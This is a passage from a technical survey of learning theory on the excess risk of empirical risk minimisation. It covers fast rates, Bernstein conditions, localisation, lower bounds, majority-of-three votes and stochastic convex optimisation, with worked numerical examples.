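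For a class of VC dimension d, Hanneke and colleagues derive from earlier work that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the excess risk of ERM is at most a constant times

√( L* (d ln(1/L*) + ln(1/δ)) / n ) + (d ln(n/d) + ln(1/δ)) / n.

Ignoring logarithms, the two terms are equal at n = d/L*, which is 1,000 samples when d = 10 and L* = 0.01. The second term is larger below d/L*, so the bound falls roughly as 1/n until the first term becomes larger and the rate slows to 1/√n. A learning problem with little noise can therefore start at the fast rate and slow down later.

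The same theorem bounds the deviation of every predictor in the class in terms of its own true risk, so the bound is tighter for predictors with lower risk. *An Optimal Agnostic PAC Algorithm* (Mathiasen, Qian and Zhivotovskiy, 2026) removes both logarithmic factors, but its bound has a constant of 2 × 10⁸ and applies to an improper learner instead of ERM.

A small L* also helps with real-valued losses, provided the loss is smooth. A loss is H-smooth if its slope changes by at most H when the prediction changes by 1. Srebro, Sridharan and Tewari (2010), in *Smoothness, Low-Noise and Fast Rates*, start from the fact that the slope of a non-negative H-smooth loss is at most √(4H × loss), so a loss near zero is nearly flat. Since Rad scales with the slope of the loss, and the relevant slope near a predictor with small risk is about √(H L(f̂)), this suggests

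L(f̂) ≤ L* + a constant × √(H L(f̂)) × Rad.

Solving for L(f̂) gives an excess risk of order H Rad² + √(H L*) Rad, which Srebro and colleagues prove up to powers of ln n. For linear predictors of bounded norm, Rad is at most BR/√n, so the excess risk falls as 1/n in any dimension when L* = 0. For the hinge loss, which has a corner and so is not smooth, the excess risk over such a class can stay at order 1/√n even when L* = 0.

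### Noise that cancels in the comparison

In all these bounds the fast rate disappears as n grows if L* is positive, but it can persist if the noise affects f and g equally. Let D be the loss of f minus the loss of g on the same random example. Its mean is E(f), the excess risk of f, and ERM can return f only if the sample average of D is zero or negative. If f and g make the same mistakes on most noisy examples, D is zero on those examples and has small variance, even though the separate losses are noisy.

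The Bernstein condition makes this precise. It holds if, for some constant c and every f in the class,

variance of D ≤ c × E(f).

For losses between 0 and 1, Bernstein's inequality, which is a version of Hoeffding's that uses the variance, then limits the probability that the average of D is zero or negative to

exp( −n E(f)² / (2c E(f) + 4E(f)/3) ) = exp( −n E(f) / (2c + 4/3) ).

One factor of E(f) cancels, so the exponent is proportional to the excess risk, as in the realisable case, rather than to its square. A union bound over M predictors shows that n = (2c + 4/3) ln(M/δ)/ε samples are enough to keep the excess risk of ERM below ε with probability at least 1 − δ.

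Suppose a labelling process flips each correct label with probability 10%, and the class contains the correct rule g, so that L* = 0.1. Where f and g disagree, f is wrong 90% of the time and g 10% of the time, so the excess risk of f is 0.8 times the probability of disagreement. D is ±1 when they disagree and 0 otherwise, so its variance is at most the probability of disagreement, which is 1/0.8 = 1.25 times the excess risk, and c = 1.25. For a million candidates and δ = 0.05, 1,289 samples guarantee an excess risk of at most 0.05, and 6,445 guarantee at most 0.01. The uniform deviation argument requires 14,004 and 350,088 samples respectively.

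The condition is weaker when the noise is concentrated near the decision boundary. In the toy problem with inputs spread uniformly between 0 and 1, suppose an input x has the label "plus" with probability x, so that the best threshold is still 0.5. A threshold at 0.5 + h disagrees with it on a fraction h of the inputs, but most of these have nearly balanced labels, so the excess risk is only h². The variance of D is therefore of order √E(f), which is much larger than E(f) when E(f) is small. Setting E(f) equal to its typical fluctuation √(√E(f)/n) gives an excess risk of order n^(−2/3), between the slow and the fast rate. In general, if the variance is at most c E(f)^β for some β between 0 and 1, the same calculation gives n^(−1/(2−β)) for a simple class. *Local Rademacher Complexities* (Bartlett, Bousquet and Mendelson, 2004) credits Mammen and Tsybakov with conditions of this kind, which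 limit how often the label probabilities come close to 1/2.

With squared loss, the Bernstein condition needs no assumption about the noise beyond boundedness, but it needs the class to be convex, meaning that every weighted average of two members is also a member. If predictions never miss the target by more than 1, the difference between two squared losses is at most twice the difference between the predictions. For a convex class, the mean squared distance between f and g is at most E(f), because g is the member closest to the best of all predictors and convexity prevents a distant member from being almost as close. Squaring the first bound and applying the second gives c = 4.

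A problem with no inputs, where the target is 1 with probability q and 0 otherwise, shows why convexity matters. If the class contains every constant between 0 and 1, ERM returns the sample mean, and its expected excess risk is q(1 − q)/n. If the class contains only the constants 0 and 1, ERM returns whichever value is more frequent. With q = 1/2 + 1/(2√n), it picks the wrong one about 16% of the time, and each mistake adds 1/√n to the risk. At n = 10,000 the expected excess risks are about 0.000025 and 0.0016. The larger class, which is convex, does better because ERM can choose a value near 1/2 when 0 and 1 are almost equally frequent.

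### Looking only near the best predictor

For infinite classes, a bound on the Rademacher complexity of the whole class again gives the rate 1/√n. Bartlett and colleagues point out that this happens because the global complexity includes predictors that ERM will almost never choose, so they use a local version instead. Let Rad(r) be the Rademacher complexity of the loss differences D whose root-mean-square size is at most r. The proof first adds every scaled-down copy of each difference, so that Rad(r)/r cannot increase as r grows.

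The critical radius r* is the smallest r for which Rad(r) ≤ r². Under the Bernstein condition, a predictor at distance r from g has an excess risk of at least about r²/c. At small distances, noise in the sample can outweigh this disadvantage, so ERM may choose the predictor. Beyond the critical radius, the noise the class can exploit is smaller than the disadvantage. Van der Laan organises the proof for losses between 0 and 1 in three steps:

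1. The **basic inequality**. This is the earlier decomposition of the excess risk, written in terms of D: E(f̂) is at most the true mean of D minus its sample average, with D taken for f = f̂.
2. **Local concentration**. Let s(f) be the standard deviation of D for predictor f, and let q = r* + √(ln(1/δ)/n). With probability at least 1 − δ, the true mean of D exceeds its sample average by at most C (s(f) q + q²) for every f in the class at once, where C is a universal constant.
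3. The **fixed point**. By the Bernstein condition, s(f̂) ≤ √(c E(f̂)), so E(f̂) ≤ C √(c E(f̂)) q + C q². The first term on the right is at most E(f̂)/2 + C² c q²/2, and moving E(f̂)/2 to the left gives E(f̂) ≤ (C² c + 2C) q².

The excess risk is therefore of order r*² + ln(1/δ)/n. Step 3 works because the excess risk appears on both sides of the inequality, but only through its square root on the right, so a large value would violate the inequality.

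The second step is the hardest, because the minimiser's distance from g is not known in advance. Xu and Zeevi (2020), in *Towards Problem-dependent Optimal Learning Rates*, use a simple version of peeling. They divide the class into shells, doubling the upper limit on the mean square of D with each shell, then prove a concentration bound for each and give each an equal share of δ. Because the limits double, about log₂ n shells cover all the relevant distances, and sharing δ among them adds only a term in ln ln n to the bound.

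Localisation does not always help when the Bernstein condition fails. For classes as rich as the monotone functions, the older local analysis bounds the excess risk of ERM at order √L* n^(−1/3), while Xu and Zeevi prove a bound of order L*^(1/4) n^(−1/2). With L* = 0.1 and a million samples, and ignoring constants, the older bound is 0.0032 and theirs is 0.00056. The older bound is therefore worse than the slow rate n^(−1/2), which is 0.001. Xu and Zeevi's L* is also smaller than the usual one, because they subtract from the loss on each example the lowest loss that any member of the class attains on it.

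Explicit constants in this theory tend to be large. Bartlett and colleagues prove one bound that multiplies the squared critical radius by 705, though they expect that more work would make this constant much smaller. For a class with p parameters, such a bound is vacuous until n is several hundred times p.

### Rates for particular classes

For a class with p parameters, such as bounded linear predictors in p dimensions, Rad(r) is of order r√(p/n). Setting this equal to r² gives r* = √(p/n) and an excess risk of order p/n. For a general class of VC dimension d, the same calculation gives an excess risk of order d ln(n/d)/n, because Rad(r) contains an extra factor √ln(1/r).

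Richer classes have no finite number of parameters, and one measures them by the size of their covers. Suppose that covering the class to accuracy t takes about exp(t^(−α)) representatives, for an entropy exponent α between 0 and 2. For functions of k inputs with s bounded derivatives, α = k/s, so more inputs make a class richer and more smoothness makes it simpler. Dudley's chaining method, applied to the scales below r, then gives

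Rad(r) ≈ (1/√n) × ∫₀ʳ t^(−α/2) dt ≈ r^(1−α/2) / √n.

Setting this equal to r² gives r^(1+α/2) = n^(−1/2), so r* is of order n^(−1/(2+α)) and the excess risk is of order

n^(−2/(2+α)).

| Class, with squared loss | Excess risk | Data needed to halve it |
|---|---|---|
| p parameters | p/n | 2 times |
| One input, two derivatives (α = 1/2) | n^(−4/5) | 2.4 times |
| One input, monotone (α = 1) | n^(−2/3) | 2.8 times |
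| Three inputs, two derivatives (α = 3/2) | n^(−4/7) | 3.4 times |

At α = 2 the exponent reaches −1/2, which is no better than the slow rate. The integral diverges for α ≥ 2, and for α > 2 ERM can do worse than other methods.

Linear predictors of bounded norm in unlimited dimensions lie at this limit. The class is convex, so the Bernstein condition holds for bounded squared loss, and yet Srebro and colleagues show that the rate 1/√n is unavoidable when L* is positive. The reason is that Rad(r) may not shrink with r. Bartlett and colleagues use a formula that covers all the intermediate cases. Let the weights have length at most 1 and let λ₁ ≥ λ₂ ≥ … be the mean squares of the inputs along their principal directions. For predictors with a root-mean-square output of at most r,

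Rad(r) ≤ √( (2/n) × (min(r², λ₁) + min(r², λ₂) + …) ).

With p directions, the bound is at most r√(2p/n), which leads to the parametric rate. When there are many directions and the inputs vary only slightly in each, every minimum equals the corresponding λᵢ, so the bound does not depend on r.

For any number of directions h, the resulting excess risk is at most a constant times h/n + √((λ_(h+1) + λ_(h+2) + …)/n), plus a confidence term of order ln(1/δ)/n. The first h directions count as parameters, and the rest contribute at the slow 1/√n rate. If the λᵢ are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, … and n = 10,000, then h/n plus the square root is 0.01 for h = 0 and about 0.0013 for h = 10. One can compute a version of this bound from the training inputs alone, without knowing the λᵢ.

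### The minimiser improves faster than its training loss does

The bounds on excess risk give little information about the training loss, because the noise that cancels between f̂ and g remains in Lₙ(f̂). *Algorithmic Stability I* (Nguyen-Cung and Nguyen, 2026) proves results on both quantities using stability, the property that replacing one training example changes the loss of the chosen predictor only slightly. If the loss has slope at most ρ and is λ-strongly convex, meaning that it curves upwards at least as fast as a parabola with second derivative λ, then with probability at least 1 − δ the excess risk of ERM is at most of order ρ² ln(1/δ)/(λn), whatever the dimension. An earlier result had an additional factor of ln n.

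With probability at least 1 − δ, the generalisation gap of an algorithm with bounded losses is at most of order γ ln(1/δ) + √(ln(1/δ)/n), where γ is the largest change in loss from replacing one training example. For strongly convex ERM, γ is of order 1/n, but the second term, the sampling error of a single fixed predictor, remains. Nguyen-Cung and Nguyen construct a stable algorithm whose gap matches this bound, so any bound based on stability alone must include this term.

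Least squares with Gaussian inputs shows the two rates in exact numbers. Each target is a linear function of p inputs plus independent Gaussian noise of variance σ², and ERM fits the p weights. The losses are unbounded, so the theorems above do not apply directly, but one can calculate the expectations. Fitting p weights removes p of the n independent components of the noise from the residuals, so the expected training loss is σ²(1 − p/n). The error in the fitted weights has covariance σ²(XᵀX)⁻¹, where X is the matrix of training inputs. The expected value of this inverse for Gaussian inputs is a standard result, and from it *Teacher Supervision, Fixed Representations and Calibration* (2026) derives an expected excess risk of exactly

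σ² p / (n − p − 1), for n > p + 1.

The average gap is therefore σ²p/n + σ²p/(n − p − 1), or about 2σ²p/n when n is large. If the new examples had the same inputs as the training examples but fresh noise, the average gap would be exactly 2σ²p/n, as Patil, Du and Tibshirani (2024) show in *Revisiting Optimism and Model Complexity in the Wake of Overparameterized Machine Learning*.

The training loss also varies from sample to sample, with standard deviation σ²√(2(n − p))/n, or about σ²√(2/n). The table gives the values for p = 100 and σ² = 1, where the best possible true risk is 1.

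| Samples | Expected training loss | Expected true risk | Average gap | Standard deviation of training loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.90 | 1.11 | 0.211 | 0.042 |
| 10,000 | 0.99 | 1.01 | 0.020 | 0.014 |
| 20,000 | 0.995 | 1.005 | 0.010 | 0.010 |
| 100,000 | 0.999 | 1.001 | 0.0020 | 0.0045 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.9999 | 1.0001 | 0.0002 | 0.0014 |

At 1,000 samples, the training loss is on average about five standard deviations below the true risk, so nearly every training set gives an underestimate. The average gap shrinks as 1/n and the standard deviation as 1/√n. They are equal when 2p/n = √(2/n), or n = 2p² = 20,000. At a million samples, the standard deviation is seven times the average gap, and the training loss is above the true risk almost as often as below it.

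One can correct for the average gap, which has a known formula, but the random variation remains. Nearly all of the true risk is the noise variance σ², which has to be estimated from n noisy targets. No unbiased estimate of σ² can have a standard deviation below σ²√(2/n). ERM can choose good weights without an estimate of σ², because the noise adds the same amount to the true risk of every candidate.

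The excess risk therefore falls as 1/n, while the error in using the training loss to estimate the true risk falls only as 1/√n. With 100 parameters and σ² = 1, an expected excess risk of 0.01 requires 10,101 samples, and a corrected training loss within 0.01 of the true risk with 95% probability requires about 77,000. If both tolerances are 0.001, the figures are about 100,000 and 7.7 million.

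## Lower bounds for empirical risk minimisation

The bounds so far are upper bounds on the excess risk of ERM. ERM might do better than they guarantee, or another learner might do better than ERM with the same data. Constructing a problem on which ERM has a large excess risk rules out the first possibility, and proving that every learner has a large excess risk on some problem rules out the second. Where the two lower bounds are of the same order, ERM is optimal up to a constant.

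### The logarithm in the realisable setting

Suppose there are k equally likely inputs and the class contains every labelling with at most d ones, so its VC dimension is d. The correct label is 0 everywhere, so every training label is 0. A classifier that assigns 1 to exactly d inputs, all missing from the sample, then has zero training loss and a true risk of d/k, and ERM may return it.

A given input is missing from a sample of size n with probability (1 − 1/k)ⁿ, or about e^(−n/k), so k e^(−n/k) inputs are missing on average. This number equals d when

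n = k ln(k/d).

At that sample size, the worst minimiser has a true risk of about d/k = d ln(k/d)/n, which is of order d ln(n/d)/n. The upper bound for ERM from the previous section has the same order, so a better analysis cannot remove its logarithm. With d = 10 and k = 200, a sample of 599 examples misses about ten inputs, and the worst minimiser still has an error of about 0.05. For d = 1 this is the coupon collector's problem of how many random draws it takes to collect all k coupons, which is 72 on average for k = 20.

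The corresponding lower bound for all learners lacks the factor ln(n/d) in ERM's rate. Take d points that the class can label in every way, give one of them probability 1 − 4ε, and split the remaining 4ε equally among the other d − 1. Choose the correct labels by tossing a fair coin for each point. A sample of size n contains on average 4εn draws of the rare points, so if n is at most (d − 1)/(8ε), at least half of the rare points are missing on average. Any learner mislabels half of the missing points on average, so its expected error is at least 4ε × ½ × ½ = ε. Requiring a small failure probability δ adds a ln(1/δ) term, which gives a lower bound of order (d + ln(1/δ))/n for every learner.

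Linear classifiers have the same weakness as the artificial class of labellings with at most d ones. If k points are evenly spaced on a circle, a straight line can cut off any one of them, so if a point is missing from the sample, some line consistent with the sample misclassifies it. In p dimensions, p/2 such circles fit in separate pairs of coordinates, and a single linear classifier can cut off one point from each. Kontorovich and Larsen (2026) use this construction in *A Fine-Grained Understanding of Uniform Convergence for Halfspaces* to prove that, for even p, with probability at least 1/15 some linear classifier has zero training loss and a true risk of at least p ln(n/p)/(144n).

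The logarithm disappears for lines in the plane that must pass through the origin. Such a line can only rotate, and the region where it disagrees with the correct line grows steadily as it rotates in either direction. For each direction, it is enough to check the first region whose probability reaches ε. The sample misses each of these two regions with probability at most (1 − ε)ⁿ, so with probability at least 1 − δ every consistent line has a true risk of at most ln(2/δ)/n. Both this class and the class of labellings with at most two ones have VC dimension 2, but the logarithm appears in the rate of ERM only for the second. The VC dimension alone therefore does not determine the rate.

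In the example with k inputs, a better rule for choosing among the minimisers would help, because the classifier that answers 0 everywhere also has zero training loss and makes no errors. For some classes, no such rule is enough. Suppose every classifier in the class labels exactly one input 1, and pick the correct classifier at random. Let the input that it labels 1 have probability zero, and let the others be equally likely. The sample again contains only zeros. A proper learner, which must return a member of the class, has to put its 1 on an input missing from the sample, and it cannot tell which one is right. With 20 inputs of positive probability, it can be certain only after it has seen all 20, which again takes 72 draws on average. An improper learner can answer 0 everywhere and needs no data. *Proper Learning, Helly Number, and an Optimal SVM Bound* (2020) uses the coupon collector's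 problem to prove, for a general family of classes, that every proper learner needs a sample of order ln(1/ε)/ε.

### Majority votes of minimisers

For decades it was unknown whether an improper learner could remove the logarithm for every class. Hanneke showed that one can in *The Optimal Sample Complexity of PAC Learning* (2015). PAC stands for "probably approximately correct" and refers to guarantees with an accuracy ε and a failure probability δ. His learner runs ERM on many overlapping parts of the training sample and classifies by majority vote. It needs of order (d + ln(1/δ))/ε examples, which matches the lower bound for all learners. According to *Majority-of-Three* (Aden-Ali, Høgsgaard and colleagues, 2024), Hanneke's learner uses about n^0.79 parts, or some 1,450 for 10,000 examples.

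Later work simplified the algorithm. Larsen (2022), in *Bagging is an Optimal PAC Learner*, proved the same guarantee for bagging, a standard heuristic from 1996 that draws each part at random from the sample with replacement, and showed that a number of parts logarithmic in n is enough. Aden-Ali and colleagues reduced the number to three. They split the data into three equal blocks, run the same ERM algorithm on each, and take the majority vote, which they proved has expected error of order d/n. Rawal and Zhivotovskiy (2026), in *Majority-of-Three is Optimal*, proved that the error of this vote is also of optimal order with probability at least 1 − δ.

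The vote errs at an input x only if at least two of the three classifiers err there, so its error is at most the sum of the probabilities of the three pairwise overlaps between their error sets. Let m = n/3 be the size of a block and q(x) the probability, over the draw of a block, that the minimiser trained on it errs at x. The expected error of one minimiser is the average of q(x) over the inputs. The blocks are independent, so two minimisers both err at x with probability q(x)², and the expected probability of each overlap is the average of q(x)².

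The proof in expectation then runs as follows:

1. For a number a between 0 and 1, let G be the set of inputs with q(x) > a, and let β be the probability of G. About βm examples of each block fall in G, and the minimiser labels all of them correctly.
2. The classical upper bound, applied to the inputs in G alone, limits the minimiser's average error within G to order d ln(βm/d)/(βm). By the definition of G, this average error is greater than a. Both can hold only if β is at most a constant times (d/(am)) ln(e/a).
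3. The average of q² is the integral of 2aβ over a from 0 to 1. The factor a cancels the 1/a in the bound on β, and the integral of ln(e/a) is 2, so the average is at most a constant times d/m.

For a single minimiser, the average of q is the integral of β without the factor a, so the 1/a remains and its integral contributes a logarithm. The logarithm therefore comes from inputs on which the minimiser rarely errs. There are enough of these to add up to a substantial error, but two independent minimisers seldom err on the same input.

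The overlap can be small on average but large on a few unlucky samples. To bound the probability of this, Rawal and Zhivotovskiy consider the r-th power of the overlap, whose expectation is the probability that r fresh inputs all fall in both error sets. They add these inputs one at a time and apply step 2 to the probability of each, given the ones before it. Each input contributes a factor of at most order (d + r)/m, and choosing r close to ln(1/δ) gives the result. They found this short argument with the help of OpenAI's model GPT-5.5 Pro, after Rawal had obtained a longer proof.

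The independence of the three blocks matters more than their size. Simon's earlier method trains the three classifiers on the first third of the data, the first two thirds and all of it. Aden-Ali and colleagues constructed a class for which this vote has an error of order d ln ln(n/d)/n, slightly worse than the vote over separate thirds, even though two of Simon's three classifiers are trained on more data.

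### Noisy labels

When L* is a constant, such as 0.3, ERM is optimal among all learners up to a constant factor. Suppose the class can label ten equally likely points in every way. At each point, one label has probability 0.55 and the other 0.45, and a coin toss decides which is which. With 1,000 samples, each point appears about 100 times. ERM chooses the more frequent label at each point, which is wrong about 16% of the time, and each wrong choice adds 0.1 to the error at that point. The expected excess risk is therefore about 0.016. Because the more probable labels were chosen at random, no learner can do better on average than ERM. With 4,000 samples and probabilities of 0.525 and 0.475, the same calculation gives 0.008. Repeating it for any d and n gives a lower bound of order √(d/n), and the excess risk of ERM has that order too.

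ERM is somewhat suboptimal when L* is small but positive. The previous section gave an upper bound of order √(L* d ln(1/L*)/n) for the main term of its excess risk, while the best lower bound for all learners has no logarithm. Hanneke and colleagues showed that neither ERM nor any other proper learner can avoid the factor √ln(1/L*). Their construction uses about d/L* inputs and the class of all labellings with exactly d ones. The correct label is 0 everywhere, so every classifier in the class is wrong on exactly the d inputs that it labels 1. A set of d inputs, unknown to the learner, is slightly less probable than the rest, and the best classifier labels those inputs 1.

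The learner's best strategy is to put its ones on the inputs that appear least often in the sample, but among d/L* inputs, some ordinary ones will be rare by chance. The d lowest counts fall below the mean by about √ln(1/L*) times the typical deviation, so the secret inputs can be less probable by a similar amount without standing out. The resulting excess risk is of order √(L* d ln(1/L*)/n) with probability at least 1/16. The factor √ln(1/L*) is 2.1 for L* = 0.01 and 3.0 for L* = 0.0001.

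Hanneke and colleagues also constructed an improper learner that avoids this factor. If all near-optimal classifiers agree on almost all inputs, ERM does not incur the logarithmic factor, because the classifiers' errors largely cancel when ERM compares them. Otherwise, the algorithm finds two near-optimal classifiers that disagree often. Exactly one of them is wrong wherever they disagree, so these inputs account for much of their combined error, and both must have a lower error rate where they agree. The algorithm repeats this search on the inputs where all pairs so far agree, until the error there is small, and then runs ERM separately on those inputs and on the rest. Kontorovich and Larsen report that its bound matches the lower bound only for L* above roughly d ln⁹(n/d)/n. Ignoring constants, this threshold falls below 1 only when n/d exceeds about 10¹³.

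In August 2026, Mathiasen and colleagues closed the remaining gap with a learner that matches the lower bound at every L* without needing to know L* in advance. It starts from a leave-one-out rule, which predicts one example's label from all the inputs and all the other labels. Each possible labelling of the n examples is a corner of an n-dimensional cube. The known labels leave two candidate labellings, which are the ends of one edge, and the rule fixes in advance which end of each edge to predict. The number of mistakes on a given labelling is then the number of edges at its corner for which the rule predicts the other end.

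Mathiasen and colleagues prove that one can fix these choices so that every labelling suffers at most s + 120√(ds) + 7202d mistakes, where s is the number of errors that the best member of the class makes on it. The coefficient of s is exactly 1, which is necessary for a bound on the excess risk. Earlier rules of this kind had larger coefficients. To obtain a guarantee that holds with high probability, they average such rules over successively longer initial parts of the sample. The final excess risk is at most a constant of order 10⁸ times

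√( L* (d + ln(1/δ)) / n ) + (d + ln(1/δ)) / n.

In the examples with noisy labels, a learner must see the same point many times to find its better label. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity of Deterministic Agnostic PAC Learning* (Ben-David, Mansouri and colleagues, 2026) considers an intermediate case, in which each input has one fixed label but no member of the class gets all the labels right. A learner can then memorise the label of every input it has seen. If no two members of the class disagree on more than K inputs, combining ERM with memorisation needs about K^(1/3) d^(2/3)/ε samples, up to logarithms and terms in δ, and for some classes no learner can succeed with fewer. With d = 10, K = 1,000 and ε = 0.01, this is about 4,600, compared with 100,000 from the general order d/ε². If K is infinite, the sample size again grows as 1/ε².

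### Choosing one predictor or combining several

With squared loss, the gap between ERM and the best learner is larger, even for a finite class. Consider M = 1,000,000 predictors, each of which outputs 0 or 1. One of them, chosen at random, matches the target 52% of the time, and each of the others tosses a fair coin on every input, independently of the target. Squared loss equals 0–1 loss on these outputs, so the better predictor has an expected loss of 0.48. With n = 10,000 examples, the training loss of one predictor has a standard deviation of 0.005, and the lowest training loss among the coin-tossing predictors is typically about 0.476. ERM therefore picks a coin-tossing predictor about 80% of the time, and its expected excess risk is about 0.016. By symmetry, no other rule that must return one of the million predictors can do better on average. For general M and n, the same construction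 gives an excess risk of order √(ln M/n).

A learner that may combine the predictors can achieve order ln M/n for every distribution. Suppose predictions and targets lie between 0 and 1. One such method works in three steps:

1. After each training example, give every predictor a weight proportional to exp(−S/2), where S is its total loss so far.
2. Record the weighted average of all the predictors, using the current weights. Including the start, when all weights are equal, this gives n + 1 averages.
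3. Output the mean of the n + 1 averages.

To bound the excess risk, imagine one more example, so that each average is tested on an example it has not seen. The function exp(−(y − z)²/2) is concave in z when y and z lie between 0 and 1. The factor exp(−loss/2) for a weighted average is therefore at least the weighted average of the separate factors, which is the ratio of the total weight after the example to the total weight before it. Multiplying over all n + 1 examples shows that the total loss of the averages is at most the total loss of any single predictor plus 2 ln M. Dividing by n + 1 and taking expectations limits the expected excess risk to

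2 ln M / (n + 1),

or 0.0028 for a million predictors and 10,000 examples. In the coin-tossing problem, combining does far better than this. The plain average of all the predictors is close to 1/2 and has a loss of about 0.25, compared with 0.48 for the best single one.

The class from the previous section that contains only the constants 0 and 1 has this problem with or without noise in the target. If the inputs are uniform between 0 and 1 and the target is 0.995x, the constant 0 has a risk 0.005 lower than the constant 1. With 10,000 examples, ERM still returns the constant 1 about 19% of the time, so the expected excess risk is about 0.001. If the gap between the slope and 1 shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, the expected excess risk also shrinks only as 1/√n.

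Mendelson (2008) proves this in general in *Lower Bounds for the Empirical Minimization Algorithm*. Suppose a target function has two best approximations in the class, as x does here. Shifting the target towards one of them by an amount proportional to 1/√n makes the excess risk of ERM at least of order 1/√n, however small the class. The hard target changes with n. If a shifted target is kept fixed as n grows, ERM reaches a faster rate on it when the class is small enough. In a convex class of the kind described in the previous section, no target has two best approximations under squared loss, so this lower bound does not apply.

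### Classes too rich for the minimiser

ERM can be suboptimal over a convex class if the class is very rich. For an entropy exponent α below 2, the rate n^(−2/(2+α)) from the previous section is the best that any learner can reach over a convex class. The best possible rate has the same form for α above 2. In that case, according to Kur and Rakhlin (2021), in *On the Minimal Error of Empirical Risk Minimization*, the excess risk of ERM can be anywhere between that rate and n^(−1/α), and both extremes occur. At α = 4, the two rates are n^(−1/3) and n^(−1/4), so halving the error takes eight times as much data at the optimal rate and sixteen times as much at the slower one.

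Chaining explains the rate n^(−1/α). When α is above 2, covers grow so quickly as the scale shrinks that each finer scale adds more to the bound than the one before. The chain has to stop at a distance of about n^(−1/α), where the remaining approximation error equals the accumulated noise. Restricting the analysis to predictors near the best one need not improve the rate, because a small neighbourhood can be as complex at fine scales as the whole class.

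Suppose the target is a member of the class plus independent noise. A different learner can ignore the fine details of the class by choosing a cover of accuracy r before seeing the data and running ERM over the cover alone. The best member of the cover has an excess risk of at most about r², and choosing among exp(r^(−α)) members adds about r^(−α)/n. These two terms are equal when r² = n^(−2/(2+α)), which is the optimal rate.

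Convex functions of several inputs are a standard example. Kur and Rakhlin take inputs spread uniformly over a cube and convex functions with slope at most 1. For functions of eight inputs, α is 4, and ERM attains only the slow rate in the worst case. The table gives orders of magnitude, without constants or logarithms.

| Convex functions of eight inputs | Excess risk | At 10,000 samples | At 1,000,000 samples |
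|---|---|---|---|
| ERM, hardest target | n^(−1/4) | 0.1 | 0.032 |
| Best learner, hardest target | n^(−1/3) | 0.046 | 0.010 |
| ERM, target made of a few flat pieces | n^(−1/2) | 0.010 | 0.001 |

The last row shows that ERM adapts to a simple target without being given the information that the target is simple. But Kur and Rakhlin prove that if the inputs are held fixed and only the noise varies, ERM cannot improve on n^(−1/2) in this example for any target in the class. If the target has few pieces, a learner given their number could approach 1/n.

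The excess risk here is the mean squared distance between the fitted function and the target, which splits into variance and squared bias. The variance measures how much the fitted function changes from sample to sample, and the bias is the difference between its average over samples and the target. Kur, Putterman and Rakhlin (2023), in *On the Variance, Admissibility, and Stability of Empirical Risk Minimization*, prove that for convex classes, fixed inputs and Gaussian noise, the variance of ERM is at most a constant times the optimal rate. They extend this to random inputs under further assumptions. So when ERM is slower than the best learner in these settings, the cause is bias. The fitted functions are close to one another but share the same error. A majority vote helps in classification because separate minimisers make different errors, but averaging least-squares fits from separate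 samples leaves the bias unchanged, so it cannot restore the optimal rate.

Kur and colleagues also give a new proof of a 2014 theorem of Chatterjee, under the same conditions. They prove that for any other method, there is some target in the class on which ERM's error is at most a constant factor larger than that method's.

### What the gaps cost in practice

For classes of finite VC dimension, the loss in accuracy from using ERM is small. In the example with k inputs, a minimiser can err only on inputs missing from its block, and on at most d of them. It follows that the expected error of the vote of three is at most 2.61d/n for any k and any choice among the missing inputs. With d = 10 and 10,000 samples, this bound is 0.0026, while a single minimiser trained on all the data has an expected error of about 0.005 at the worst k. With a million samples, the figures are 0.000026 and about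 0.00009. On a problem designed to make ERM fail, the vote therefore reduces the error by a factor of about two in the first case and between three and four in the second.

The proven guarantees are far weaker than this example suggests. The bound of Rawal and Zhivotovskiy is 10⁷ (d + ln(1/δ))/n. For d = 10 and δ = 0.05, it is vacuous below 130 million samples, and it is smaller than the classical bound for a single minimiser only when n exceeds about 2^(6.5 million). For the same d and δ, the theorem of Mathiasen and colleagues is vacuous below about 3.4 billion samples. The constants come from the proofs, and the algorithms may perform much better, but these theorems are too weak to use for choosing a sample size.

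The optimal learners also depend more heavily on independent data than ERM does. Larsen, Pabbaraju and Shetty (2026), in *Learning with Monotone Adversarial Corruptions*, let an adversary see n independent examples and add others of its choice, all correctly labelled. ERM keeps its guarantee of order d ln(n/d)/n however many examples the adversary adds, because any classifier with zero training loss still fits the n original ones. For majority votes over large parts of the data, including the vote of three, a constant number of added examples is enough to restore the logarithmic factor. The one-inclusion graph algorithm, a leave-one-out rule with an optimal expected error of at most d/(n + 1) on independent data, can have an error of 1/4 for a class of VC dimension 1. Curating training data can break independence in a similar way, so the optimal learners may lose their logarithmic advantage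 in practice.

The polynomial gap for rich classes is much larger. With α = 4, and again ignoring constants, ERM needs 100 million samples to reach an excess risk of 0.01 on the hardest target, while the best learner needs one million. ERM over a cover reaches the optimal rate but is impractical here, because at this excess risk the cover has accuracy 0.1 and about e^10,000 members, too many for any computer to search one by one. Least squares over all convex functions, by contrast, is a convex optimisation problem that a computer can solve efficiently.

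## Convex problems in which the minimiser overfits

With the 0–1 loss and a finite VC dimension, ERM needs at most a logarithmic factor more data than the best learner. In stochastic convex optimisation, this factor can grow in proportion to the number of parameters.

A predictor is now a vector w of p numbers with length at most 1, and ℓ(w, z) is its loss on an example z. The loss must be convex in w, meaning that between any two vectors it never rises above the straight line joining its values at those two vectors. It must also be 1-Lipschitz in w, meaning that it changes by at most the distance w moves. These are the only conditions on the loss, so it need not involve a label. For instance, ℓ(w, z) = ‖w − z‖ gives the problem of finding the centre of an unknown distribution.

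### Two methods that do not depend on p

One-pass stochastic gradient descent (SGD) starts at w₁ = 0 and reads each example once. It moves w by η times the gradient of that example's loss, in the downhill direction, and returns w to the nearest point of the unit ball if it has left. The output is the average of w₁, …, wₙ. If w* is the best vector and gₜ is the gradient at step t, the guarantee follows in three steps:

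1. Returning to the ball never increases the distance to w*, and gₜ has length at most 1, so ‖wₜ₊₁ − w*‖² ≤ ‖wₜ − w*‖² − 2η⟨gₜ, wₜ − w*⟩ + η².
2. By convexity, the loss of wₜ on example t exceeds that of w* by at most ⟨gₜ, wₜ − w*⟩. Adding up the first inequality over all n steps limits the total excess loss to 1/(2η) + ηn/2, which is √n for η = 1/√n.
3. Since wₜ depends only on earlier examples, example t is fresh, and the expected loss of wₜ on it equals its expected true risk. On average, the true risks of w₁, …, wₙ are therefore at most 1/√n above L*. By convexity, the same holds for the true risk of their average.

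With 100 samples, the expected excess risk is at most 0.1 for any p. No learner can guarantee an expected excess risk of ε with fewer than order 1/ε² samples, even for p = 1, for example when the loss is w or −w depending on the toss of a slightly biased coin.

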